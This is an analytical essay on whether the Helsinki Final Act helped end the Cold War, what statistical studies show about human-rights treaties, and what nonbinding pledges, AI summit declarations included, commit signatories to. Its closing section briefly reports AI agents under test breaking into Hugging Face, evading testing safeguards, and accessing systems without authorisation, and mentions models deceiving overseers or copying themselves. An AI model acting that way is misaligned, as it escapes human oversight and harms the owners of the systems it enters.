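Economic stagnation is probably the most common alternative explanation. By Western estimates, Soviet output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 2 per cent in the early 1980s. Oil and gas brought in more than half of Soviet hard currency, and the average price of crude fell from about $28 a barrel in 1985 to about $14 in 1986, as Gorbachev was starting his reforms. This gave him good reason to want a cheaper foreign policy and better relations with the West, but stagnation does not explain why he let allied governments fall. The Nation's *Empire Falls* distinguishes stagnation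 from collapse, and governments have survived much worse, as North Korea's did during the famine of the 1990s.

Debt affected some countries more than others. From about 1970, East European governments borrowed from the West to buy modern machinery, expecting to repay the loans by exporting what it produced. They found few buyers and took out new loans to service the old ones. By 1989 Poland owed roughly $40 billion and Hungary roughly $20 billion. The historian Stephen Kotkin, in an interview with Princeton University, compares these economies to a Ponzi scheme and argues that dependence on capitalist lenders demoralised the people who ran them. But Czechoslovakia had borrowed little and Romania had repaid what it owed, and both governments fell. Debt may better explain why Polish and Hungarian leaders were willing to negotiate early than why the whole bloc fell.

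Some American writers give most of the credit to the arms race and President Ronald Reagan. Francis Sempa, reviewing a book on Helsinki for the Kirk Center, argues that Reagan's military build-up stretched Soviet resources "to the breaking point" and that American and Saudi oil policy added to the pressure. Sempa gives no figures, but Western estimates put Soviet military spending at around 15 per cent of national output in the 1980s, against about 6 per cent in the United States. The burden was heavy, but it had been heavy for decades, and Gorbachev's predecessors had responded to American pressure by spending more and arresting more dissidents. The arms race helps to explain why Gorbachev wanted agreements, though another leader could have responded differently.

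Solidarity was a cause of political change in Poland with its own history. Polish workers had forced the government to retreat over prices in 1970, five years before the Act, and did so again in 1976. In 1978 the cardinals elected a Polish pope, John Paul II, whose visits home in 1979, 1983 and 1987 drew enormous crowds. Solidarity claimed about ten million members in 1981, and although martial law drove it underground, by 1989 the government needed its cooperation. It is hard to argue that strikers in Gdańsk needed Principle VII. The Act played the much smaller role of giving their foreign supporters something to cite after martial law was declared.

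Gorbachev's choices come closest to being indispensable. The Soviet Union had more than 600,000 troops in Eastern Europe, and until the late 1980s its allies could expect Moscow to use them to keep communists in power under the Brezhnev Doctrine. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that countries were free to choose their own systems. The following August, the Polish party leader Mieczysław Rakowski told him that a state of emergency would not help, and Gorbachev agreed that another round of martial law was impossible. That autumn the 380,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks.

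Nationalism did more to break up the Soviet Union than to free Eastern Europe. On 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, the Politburo was discussing secession in the Baltic republics, and the Soviet prime minister said, "I smell an overall collapse." Timothy Garton Ash, a historian who witnessed many of that year's demonstrations, reports this in The New York Review of Books. He also summarises Mark Kramer's finding that influence ran mainly from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe in 1986–88, in both directions in 1989, and mainly from Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union in 1990–91.

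The Helsinki groups can reasonably claim some influence here. Levko Lukianenko, a founder of the Ukrainian group, led its successor in 1988 and drafted Ukraine's declaration of independence in August 1991. That December more than 90 per cent of voters approved it, and the Soviet Union dissolved within weeks. But a Soviet court had first sentenced Lukianenko in 1961 for advocating Ukrainian independence, so he did not get that aim from the Final Act. The Act brought him colleagues and publicity, and it gave the authorities another reason to imprison him.

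### Whether organised opposition mattered

In *Uncivil Society* (2009), excerpted in Far Outliers' *1989* (2023), Kotkin argues that historians have been studying the wrong people. In his view, the collapse happened inside the communist establishment, among the party bosses, police chiefs and generals whom he calls "uncivil society". Poland had a real opposition, and Hungary partly fits that description, although reform communists there had to build up the opposition to have someone to negotiate with. He writes that the focus on opposition "falls into the realm of fiction" everywhere else.

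He points out that the huge street protests of 1989 were in East Germany and Romania, which had dreaded security police and little organised opposition, and not in Poland. He likens them to a bank run, in which each depositor rushes to withdraw money because others are. The communist establishments gave way because they no longer believed in what they were defending. Romania had fewer than a thousand communists in the 1940s, but they were sure that history was on their side. By the 1980s the party was huge but had lost that confidence.

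Garton Ash thinks this goes much too far. People in a bank run have no organisation and no plan for a better bank. But in Prague, a few dissidents and students created Civic Forum within days. The movement helped turn demonstrations into a general strike, and 300,000 people on Wenceslas Square chanted for Havel to become president. A tiny opposition can grow very fast once people are willing to protest, so the police count of sixty activists doesn't show that they were unimportant. Kramer adds in *Demise of the Soviet Bloc* that nobody in Eastern Europe could be sure how Moscow would react, and that millions of people had to overcome their fear.

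Kotkin's account of Prague does not easily explain the general strike, which probably needed organisers. He is more convincing on Romania and Bulgaria, where one cannot find a group like Civic Forum before the government fell.

The Act contributed to the collapse through the dissidents only if they affected the outcome and the Act gave them something they would otherwise have lacked. Kotkin denies that they affected the outcome, at least outside Poland. Garton Ash insists that they did, but has called the Act's transforming effect on their societies a "Helsinki myth" that people constructed afterwards.

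### The historians' dispute

Peter and Wentker (2012), in *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt*, contrast Garton Ash's "myth" with Thomas's "effect". Garton Ash attributes the revolutions to economic and social forces within the communist countries, and above all to courageous opponents of the regimes, with Western policy in second or third place. Peter and Wentker find that more recent research gives the CSCE a larger role. They add that the conferences also had an influence largely unrelated to dissidents, by giving smaller communist states more room for a foreign policy of their own. They count Poland, which escaped a Soviet invasion after 1980, among these states. The Act is only one possible reason Poland was not invaded. The Soviet army was already fighting in Afghanistan, and Kotkin cites evidence that Andropov privately thought the Soviet Union could not afford another intervention.

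In January 2020, the historians' network H-Diplo published a roundtable on Michael Cotey Morgan's book *The Final Act* (2018). Diplomatizzando's *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020) reproduces it. In the roundtable, Vladislav Zubok, a historian who grew up in the Soviet Union, writes that "Helsinkiphilia" became almost a fad among theorists who explain the end of the Cold War by ideas and norms. He doubts that private human-rights activism was as influential as Snyder and others claim. He calls Gorbachev's leadership "the strangest accident in Soviet history" and blames the rapid collapse on his badly designed reforms. He also points to China, whose leaders rejected Western norms and stayed in power.

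Sempa's objection is broader. He accuses Morgan of believing that "ideas trump geopolitics", and lists what Moscow did during détente, including sending Cuban forces to Africa and invading Afghanistan. The list is good evidence that the Act did not restrain Soviet foreign policy in the 1970s, but much weaker evidence about the late 1980s, when Soviet policy changed direction.

Morgan's position is more moderate than Sempa suggests. He argues that the Act helped persuade some communist leaders to loosen their controls, strengthened those who wanted to go further, and later supplied the principles for the peace settlement, but he says explicitly that it did not cause the end of the Cold War. In his reply to the reviewers, he concludes that the Act shaped "the speed and the manner" of the Soviet order's unravelling.

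Gottfried Niedhart, another contributor to the H-Diplo roundtable, thinks even this gives the Act too much weight. He asks whether the Act shaped the imagination of Ceaușescu or Honecker, and suspects that Gorbachev acted because the Soviet economy was weak and the empire was expensive. West Germany had money to offer, and Niedhart thinks the negotiations over German unification ended as "a matter of cash". He calls the Act a catalyst for an existing Western strategy.

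Thomas and Snyder are most convincing when they describe how the Act connected dissidents with foreign governments. The sceptics are right that this connection does not by itself explain why Moscow gave way. Morgan has the best evidence on that point, because he shows Gorbachev using the Act in arguments with his own colleagues.

### Gorbachev's reforms without the Final Act

Suppose the Geneva talks had failed in 1975 and the CSCE had never met again, but everything else had stayed the same as far as possible. Gorbachev would still have become Soviet leader in March 1985, the oil price would still have fallen, and Solidarity would still have existed.

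Gorbachev would probably still have tried to reform the Soviet system without the CSCE, since his main reasons were domestic. Morgan concedes that Gorbachev might well have carried out the same policies.

Some concessions would have been harder to win inside the Soviet government without the Final Act. Gorbachev told the Politburo that the third basket obliged the Soviet Union to stop jamming Western radio. He also ordered the army to comply with the CSCE's rules on military openness, although the chief of the general staff objected. Without the Act, he could have cited the UN covenants on free expression, but they did not cover manoeuvres, so he would have had to negotiate such rules from the beginning or give up the idea. These changes might have come later or in a weaker form.

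Gorbachev's refusal to use force in Eastern Europe depended less on the Act. Garton Ash thinks Gorbachev saw economic cooperation with West Germany as the best hope of modernising the Soviet Union, and did not want to risk it by supporting repression in East Germany. That motive would have been just as strong without Helsinki. Events in Poland would probably have followed much the same course too. In Prague, Charter 77 could still have relied on the covenants, but its leaders might have been less well known abroad, and perhaps less ready to take over.

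Without the Final Act, events would probably have differed most in 1990. When Gorbachev resisted a united Germany in NATO, Western governments could remind him that the Final Act allowed peaceful changes of borders and let each state choose its alliances. Without it, they would have needed other arguments or more money, though Niedhart would say the money was enough.

The weakest assumption in this exercise is that Gorbachev would have been the same. Anatoly Kovalev, who led the Soviet delegation at Geneva, hoped the Act would help humanise the Soviet system, and later found a sympathetic audience among Gorbachev's advisers. If fifteen years of CSCE diplomacy changed how such officials thought, removing it would also change the advice Gorbachev received, though nobody has measured how much.

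The reverse case, the Final Act without Gorbachev, actually occurred in the Soviet Union from 1975 to 1985. By 1985 most of the country's Helsinki monitors were in prison or abroad. The Act could have been having a slow effect during those years, but the government did not begin to yield until its leader changed. On this evidence, Gorbachev was close to necessary for the collapse, while the Act at most made it somewhat faster, more orderly or more peaceful.

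### The commitments after 1990

On 21 November 1990 the CSCE's leaders held their first summit since Helsinki and signed the Charter of Paris. They undertook to strengthen democracy as "the only system of government of our nations". Drafting was quick because the Soviet government no longer disputed the basic ideas. In October 1991, at a meeting in Moscow less than three months before the Soviet government fell, the participating states declared human-rights commitments "matters of direct and legitimate concern to all participating States". This settled the old argument on paper about whether Principle VI ruled out foreign criticism.

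Both documents were stronger than the Final Act but still had no legal force. They also show the selection effect, since governments found it easy to promise democracy when most of them wanted it, or wanted to look as if they did.

The former Soviet republics soon joined the CSCE, which became the OSCE in 1995, and so took on the same commitments. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became democracies. In Central Asia, according to Foroughi in *The Helsinki Final Act four decades on*, only Kyrgyzstan became more open or democratic, and most of the new states became Soviet-style dictatorships. The commitments were identical, so something else must account for the difference. Kotkin points to the European Union, which required countries that wanted to join to build courts and institutions that met its standards. Of the two groups, only the Baltic states had the prospect of joining. This is linkage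 followed by hardening, because membership turned political promises into enforceable law.

Foroughi also describes how far the OSCE had moved from the methods of the dissidents, whose Moscow Helsinki Group had begun in 1976 with one man's case. In 2017 the OSCE's secretary general, Lamberto Zannier, told him that individual human-rights cases were a matter for governments and that the organisation had no mandate to take them up.

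Russia's conduct is the clearest evidence that the effect can be reversed. It annexed Crimea in 2014, invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 and then proclaimed the annexation of four more regions. In *Russia keeps violating a major Cold War deal*, Averre (2026) identifies breaches of the Final Act's principles on sovereign equality, the use of force and territorial integrity. In March 2022, 45 states used a procedure from the 1991 Moscow document to commission an expert report on the invasion without Russia's consent. The experts found clear patterns of violations by Russian forces, but the procedure gave nobody the power to stop them.

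Binding commitments failed too, so the evidence does not show that the promises failed because they were nonbinding. The invasion also broke the UN Charter, which is a treaty. Russia belonged to the European Convention on Human Rights until 2022, but the Convention, which has its own court, did not protect Russia's dissidents.

Activists revived the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1989, and Alexeyeva led it from 1996 until shortly before her death in 2018. On 25 January 2023 a Moscow court ordered it closed at the request of the justice ministry, which complained that the group had worked outside the region where it was registered. The Soviet police had needed years of arrests to silence the group, while the Russian authorities needed only an administrative rule. Western governments had already imposed extensive sanctions over Ukraine by then, so they had few further penalties to threaten on the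 group's behalf.

At talks in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, Russia's chief negotiator, Vladimir Medinsky, called for a new European security settlement "imbued with the spirit of Helsinki". He had not spoken to any European representatives there. Russian officials argue that NATO's enlargement violated the Final Act, which refers to the indivisibility of security in Europe. In a 1999 charter, Russia and Western governments also agreed that no state should strengthen its security at the expense of others. But Principle I of the Final Act recognises each state's right to join an alliance or stay neutral, and Russia has demanded that Ukraine give up that choice.

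Medinsky's appeal shows that a government can cite the same text as its critics, even while breaking it. Dissidents gained from the Act when they had some freedom to collect evidence, a foreign audience that wanted it, and a government with something to lose. Ukraine can still present its own reading to sympathetic governments. In Russia, the group that Orlov founded to compare Soviet conduct with the Act no longer has the legal right to exist.

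## Evidence from statistical studies and other nonbinding agreements

The Helsinki Final Act may have been an exception. One way to check is to compare many countries that made human-rights commitments with many that did not. Hug and Wegmann (2012) describe a split between scholars who make such comparisons and scholars who study particular countries. The statistical results are mixed, while the country studies tend to credit campaigners with considerable influence. The main statistical studies cover binding treaties, so they test Helsinki only indirectly.

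### Whether human-rights treaties reduce abuses

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than those that had not, but perhaps only because countries with good records were more likely to ratify. Hathaway therefore adjusted for democracy, wealth, war and the previous year's record. She also included the number of years since ratification to detect slow effects.

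After these adjustments, no treaty was reliably associated with better conduct. Members of the Genocide Convention had worse records than expected, as did members of the Torture Convention in one of two versions of the analysis. Full democracies had better records than expected under some treaties, but not under the Torture Convention.

Hathaway suggests that governments can relieve pressure for real change by ratifying a treaty, which is easy and earns approval. But governments with worse records may also be more likely to ratify, the reverse of the usual selection effect. Researchers usually correct for this with an "instrument", something that affects whether a country ratifies but does not otherwise influence its conduct. Hathaway could not find one and did not rule out this explanation.

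Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied repression in 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state every year on a five-point scale covering political killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They compared these scores with how many of six main UN treaties the state had ratified and how many international nongovernmental organisations had members there. States with more treaties were more repressive than expected, and states with more memberships were less repressive. They call this the "paradox of empty promises", in which governments sign for show and activists then use the treaties against them. They name Thomas's book on Helsinki as a rare earlier work with a similar argument.

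In their figures, each additional treaty lowers a state's score on the underlying scale by 0.069 and each additional membership raises it by about 0.0003, so it takes about 230 memberships to offset one treaty. The average state in the data had about 495 memberships and just under two treaties, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

The membership result is limited evidence for the effect of monitoring groups, because the count includes organisations of every kind and a government that lets its citizens join them is probably less repressive to begin with. The treaty result is also uncertain. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui control for each state's past repression, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether ratification made repression worse or whether it was already getting worse. When they allowed for conditions common to all states in a given year, the treaty effect stayed negative but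 was no longer statistically significant.

The scores may also be misleading. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose reports supply the data, had become stricter. The same conduct would then earn a worse score in 1999 than in 1976, and by 1999 states had also ratified more treaties. After correcting for the stricter standards, Fariss found that states that had ratified treaties tended to respect rights more. This finding undermines the idea that treaties increase repression, although it does not prove that they reduce it.

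Simmons argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that an average over all countries hides the effect of human rights treaties. On this account, people use a treaty when they have both a motive and the means, so their incentive to act depends on the value of winning a right multiplied by the chance of winning it. In an example with invented numbers, a right is worth 10 to people in a stable autocracy, who have a 5 per cent chance of getting it. It is worth 6 in a country in transition, where the chance is 50 per cent, and only 1 in a stable democracy, where people already have most rights and the chance is 90 per cent. The expected values are 0.5, 3 and 0.9, so people in the country in transition have the most reason to act.

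Simmons finds that ratification was followed by improvements in civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and freedom from torture, especially in countries that were neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies. The study deals with the selection effect more seriously than earlier attempts did. It compares each country with its own past and uses instruments such as the type of legal system, the difficulty of ratifying a treaty and the number of neighbouring countries that had ratified. Ratification by neighbours is a doubtful instrument, though, because a whole region may ratify treaties while it is becoming freer for other reasons.

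Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012), in *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?*, accept Simmons's findings for young democracies but point out that the improvements were small. In their own study of autocracies, rulers who had tortured more were more likely to join the main treaties, and joining had at best a small effect on what they did next. Those who joined also stayed in power longer than those who did not, the opposite of what the collapse claim predicts.

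In earlier work the same two scholars explained this pattern as a signal. A leader who joins the Torture Convention and goes on torturing risks prosecution if he loses power, so joining shows his opponents that he does not expect to lose it. A nonbinding promise carries no such risk, so if they are right, leaders should not be able to use texts like the Final Act to send this signal.

*Justice Lost*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's 2007 follow-up, mostly found no improvement among the most repressive states, even many years after ratification. For the Soviet Union, Simmons's theory fits the dates better than a delayed effect does. The dissidents of 1976 had a motive but hardly any means, and they gained the means only when Gorbachev loosened controls a decade later. On this reading, a text can become useful long after governments sign it, but only once something else has opened up the political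 system.

### What these results imply for nonbinding texts

Simmons concedes that an agreement without legal force may raise expectations much as a treaty does, and mentions the "much vaunted 'Helsinki effect'". In the book's theory, a treaty can change conduct in three ways: it can get onto the national agenda because a legislature has to ratify it, lawyers can rely on it in court, and citizens can organise around it. But only the last of these clearly works for a nonbinding text, because governments can usually sign a declaration without a vote in parliament, and judges seldom enforce one.

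The case of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, shows how much the second route can matter. His government ratified the Torture Convention in 1988, and as Simmons notes, he did not expect anyone to use it against him. After police arrested him in London in 1998, Britain's highest court ruled that he could face extradition for torture. It limited the ruling to acts committed after the treaty took effect between the countries involved, a cutoff it could not have based on a nonbinding declaration.

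Even if binding treaties do little in autocracies, nonbinding ones do not necessarily do less. Legal force had added little to the UN covenants in the Soviet bloc, and the Final Act, unlike the covenants, came with review meetings among governments that were also negotiating about trade and arms. The statistics are a reason to expect small effects from a promise alone, but they do not measure the effect of a promise when another government makes something valuable depend on keeping it.

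Survey experiments can compare legal forms more directly. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, reports surveys of well-informed people in the United States and Colombia between 2005 and 2011. Respondents said whether their government should follow rules against psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that the Convention Against Torture outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified it. Those who read this were more inclined to hold their government to the rules.

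The other half read nothing about any commitment, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of law from the effect of having promised. Separating them would require a third group, told of a nonbinding pledge with the same content. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz came a little closer to this in 2022 with experiments on the Paris climate agreement, whose emissions targets are not legally binding. Americans who read that foreign countries had criticised the United States for falling short became more supportive of compliance. People can evidently care about a target without legal force, but the experiments varied the criticism, not the legal form. Whether voters punish a broken pledge as severely as a broken treaty remains open, and in an autocracy they have few ways to punish either.

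### Environmental promises in both forms

In environmental policy, governments have sometimes made binding and nonbinding promises about the same problem. David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff collected fourteen case studies in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998). They found that governments usually complied with binding agreements, largely because they had promised only what they knew they could deliver. Nonbinding promises were often more ambitious.

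Pollution of the North Sea is their best-known example. Treaties of 1972 and 1974 had set up commissions to control dumping and pollution from land, but the commissions worked slowly. In November 1987 the environment ministers of the surrounding countries met in London and declared that they would roughly halve the nutrients and toxic substances reaching vulnerable parts of the sea between 1985 and 1995. The declaration had no legal force, and the ministers agreed to meet again in 1990 to review their progress.

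Over the next few years, the countries largely stopped dumping industrial waste and burning waste at sea. Most came close to the target for phosphorus, much of which they could remove at sewage works. They missed the nitrogen target by a wide margin because a large share of it came from farms and farmers resisted. The declaration probably deserves some credit, since it gave officials a numerical target and a deadline, which the treaties had not. But an algal bloom and an epidemic that killed thousands of seals also alarmed the public in 1988, and in 1991 the European Community turned parts of the programme into binding rules on sewage and nitrates.

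A second pair of promises shows that ambitious targets are harder to meet. In 1988, European governments signed a binding protocol to hold emissions of nitrogen oxides at their 1987 level by the end of 1994. At the same time, twelve of them made a nonbinding declaration that they would cut emissions by about 30 per cent by 1998. Several of the twelve, including Norway, missed the larger target. The declaration therefore had a worse compliance rate, but, as Downs and colleagues warn, that rate is a poor guide to which text did more to reduce pollution. A country that promises a 30 per cent cut and achieves 15 per cent has reduced its emissions more than one that promises to hold them steady and does so.

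Governments now make many nonbinding agreements. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, who also wrote the 2002 study, built two databases of American nonbinding agreements and found more than three thousand. They argue that such agreements increasingly overshadow treaties. Until a new law took effect in 2023, American officials did not have to publish these agreements or report them systematically to Congress. Two ministries can still coordinate through a secret or obscure agreement, but citizens cannot cite it if they have never seen it.

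K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British-funded research programme, repeats the usual reasons for this popularity, which are speed and wide participation, but does not test them. It also treats the wide adoption of UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics as a sign that they are likely to be effective. Wide adoption could equally mean that the recommendations require little change, or that governments see no risk in ignoring them.

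### The Universal Declaration of 1948

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948, by 48 votes to none. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia were among the eight states that abstained. Eleanor Roosevelt, who had chaired the drafting, told the Assembly that the declaration was not a treaty.

The Declaration's promises took a long time to become binding law. The first of the six main UN treaties that Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui list, on racial discrimination, dates from 1965. The two general covenants, which turned most of the Declaration's content into law, followed in 1966 and took another ten years to come into force. By the time Charter 77 cited the covenants, the Declaration's promises were almost thirty years old.

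The Declaration also influenced national constitutions without first becoming law. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and Simmons compared the world's constitutions in *Getting to Rights* (2013) and found that international rights documents, beginning with the Declaration, had shaped which rights drafters included, even in countries that had not legally committed to the documents. Legal commitment strengthened the effect. The selection effect is less of a worry here than with signatures, because many of the constitutions belonged to states that were colonies in 1948 and had no part in the vote.

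However, writing a right into a constitution does not ensure that the government respects it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, yet the state sent people to labour camps for exercising it. The Declaration is strong evidence that a nonbinding text can supply the wording of later law, but weaker evidence that such a text changes how governments behave.

### The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

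The UN Guiding Principles took a shorter path into law. In 2004 governments declined to back a stricter draft on companies' duties, and the UN then appointed the political scientist John Ruggie to find something they could accept. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed Ruggie's principles unanimously in June 2011. Under the principles, companies should carry out "due diligence", which means looking for harm to people in their own operations and supply chains, acting on what they find and reporting on it.

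In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. Campaigners could now point to a disaster and to an agreed standard that companies had failed to meet. France passed the first general due-diligence law in 2017, Germany and Norway followed in 2021, and the European Union adopted a directive in 2024. The French law has had at least some effect in court. In December 2023 a Paris judge ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan for preventing abuses.

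Businesses and several governments then complained about the cost. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament agreed to cut the directive back before it applied to anyone. They raised the thresholds for EU companies from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and dropped the common rules on civil liability.

Even so, the largest companies will have legal duties that did not exist in 2011, and Ruggie's principles provided the idea and much of the vocabulary. The disaster probably did more than the principles to make legislators act. But without the principles, legislators would have had to agree on what companies owe to workers they do not employ, and the failure of 2004 suggests that this would have been slow.

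### The aid target, and promises nobody remembers

In October 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in development aid by the middle of the decade. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published each donor's figure every year since. Donors gave about a third of one per cent on average in both 1970 and 2024, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the target in 2024.

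This is close to the case in the earlier worked example where every breach becomes public but the government has little to lose. The people who would gain from more aid cannot vote in donor countries. Making the target law did not help much in Britain, which did so in 2015 but cut its aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021 and announced in 2025 that it would cut it again to 0.3 per cent. The target may have helped aid supporters in a few countries, but support for aid was already unusually strong there.

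People remember the aid target because campaigners still cite it, but most nonbinding promises are forgotten. This distorts any list of cases, including the ones in this section. Suppose governments make 3,000 such promises, and 30 of them (1 per cent) eventually change someone's conduct. Suppose also that historians write about 27 of those 30, because their effects are interesting, but only 10 of the other 2,970. A reader of their work would find that 27 of 37 promises (73 per cent) had mattered.

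The numbers are invented, and many real agreements are routine arrangements that nobody expects to change much. But the same bias appears within the Final Act. People remember Principle VII and the clauses on divided families, while few could say what the signatories promised about tourism or the Mediterranean. The bias probably also explains part of the disagreement between case studies and statistics that *Seeing Double* (2009) reviews, since researchers are more likely to write case studies of countries where a commitment visibly worked.

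### When nonbinding promises have mattered

No complete list of nonbinding promises exists, so nobody can calculate their success rate. The better-documented cases can still show which features tend to occur together.

| Commitment | Exact target? | Who checked? | What could a government lose? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, 1948 | No | Almost nobody at first | Very little | Treaties from 1965, and many constitutions |
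| Aid target, 1970 | Yes | OECD, every year | Very little | Average aid hardly changed |
| Final Act, Principle VII, 1975 | No | Monitoring groups and review meetings | Trade and arms agreements, at times | Fewer Soviet arrests when these were at stake, more when they were not |
| North Sea declaration, 1987 | Yes | Ministers, at later meetings | Standing with neighbours and voters | Phosphorus target nearly met, nitrogen missed |
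| Guiding Principles, 2011 | No | Campaigners and investors | Support at home, after Rana Plaza | Laws from 2017, weakened in 2025 |

Precision and monitoring were clearly not enough to make donor governments meet the aid target. No group with power over those governments wanted them to keep the promise. Western negotiators had such power over Moscow in the late 1970s, and North Sea voters had some over their own ministers. Progress also depended on how hard it was to comply, and governments made more of it where they could change a sewage works than where they had to confront farmers.

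Nonbinding texts have hardened into law in a different way. The Universal Declaration and the Guiding Principles changed law without exact targets or heavy pressure at the start, because later legislators could use their agreed wording when events created a demand for rules. This can take six years or almost thirty, and it depends on someone still seeing the old text as the obvious starting point.

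Few of these conditions have to exist on the day of signing. Nobody was monitoring Principle VII in August 1975, and the Guiding Principles received little public attention before the factory collapse. After six months, an observer could have dismissed either text with good reason, but mistakenly. Dismissing the aid target that early would have been correct, as it probably would have been for most of the promises now forgotten.

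## What the AI declarations commit their signatories to

The first AI declaration came out of a summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union endorsed it, including those of the United States and China. Governments and companies signed many more over the next three years. Some of the later promises are much firmer than anything in the first declaration, but China has signed none of the firmer ones, and the United States has signed only one, which is domestic.

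### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The signatories at Bletchley agreed that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. It was unusual for American and Chinese officials to endorse the same statement on this subject. But the signatories promised very little. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but no developer signed. Their firmest undertakings, both easy to keep, were to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

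The next summit, in Seoul, produced two government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement the next day. China is missing from both lists in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration mostly uses the verbs "recognize", "support" and "welcome". The ministers were more specific about the danger. They described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe. They set the next summit, in France, as a target date, but only for "the ambition of developing proposals".

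Sixteen companies promised more when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. Most large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Baidu, did not sign. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, stating which severe risks it would test for and what it would do if it found them. Each also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

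No government has signed anything as strong as that last promise. But each company sets its own thresholds and can move one it is about to cross. The publication deadline was harder to get around, because anyone could check online that day whether a company had published.

In Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025, about sixty countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China was among the signatories, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. The signatories wanted AI to be accessible, safe, trustworthy and good for workers and the environment. Most tangibly, they welcomed an observatory on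 AI's energy use, involving the International Energy Agency. They did not return to the thresholds ministers had discussed in Seoul.

About ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, including China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had not signed the previous summit's declaration. It covers seven themes, among them access to computing resources, skills, science and trustworthy AI. Its practical parts are joint projects, such as a charter on spreading AI more widely and a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks. Participation is voluntary, so a country that ignores all of these projects breaks no promise. Several companies separately agreed to share anonymised information on how people use their models and to test those models in more languages.

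### Two texts in September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Until then, governments had written about what AI might do, but on 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway, with others, could report that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories, from twenty countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and France's absence made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

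Others would have to do most of what these leaders called for. The leaders asked companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access, but no company signed. Testing becomes mandatory only when a legislature requires it, and the twenty governments could have promised to introduce such laws but did not. The leaders also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. A government could claim to have done this after only discussing the idea.

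Eight days later President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed an accord at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed at Seoul, are not on the list. No other government took part.

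According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to introduce "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the reports. The controls are meant to track what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend. An outsider could find out fairly easily whether a company had hired an auditor and formed a committee, but it would be harder to learn what the auditor found, since the reports go to the board.

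Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase similar to the diplomats' "politically binding". He told reporters he expected the companies to police one another because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also spoke of appointing an overseer and a committee of about ten people. But he announced no means of enforcement, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, described the commitments as voluntary. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research institute, objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

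There is also a selection effect here, since the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, as the Associated Press noted. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden that included testing by outside experts before release. The newest part of the accord may be a sentence that contains no commitment. In it, the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Legislators who want to codify them can now quote Trump and six of the largest companies in the field.

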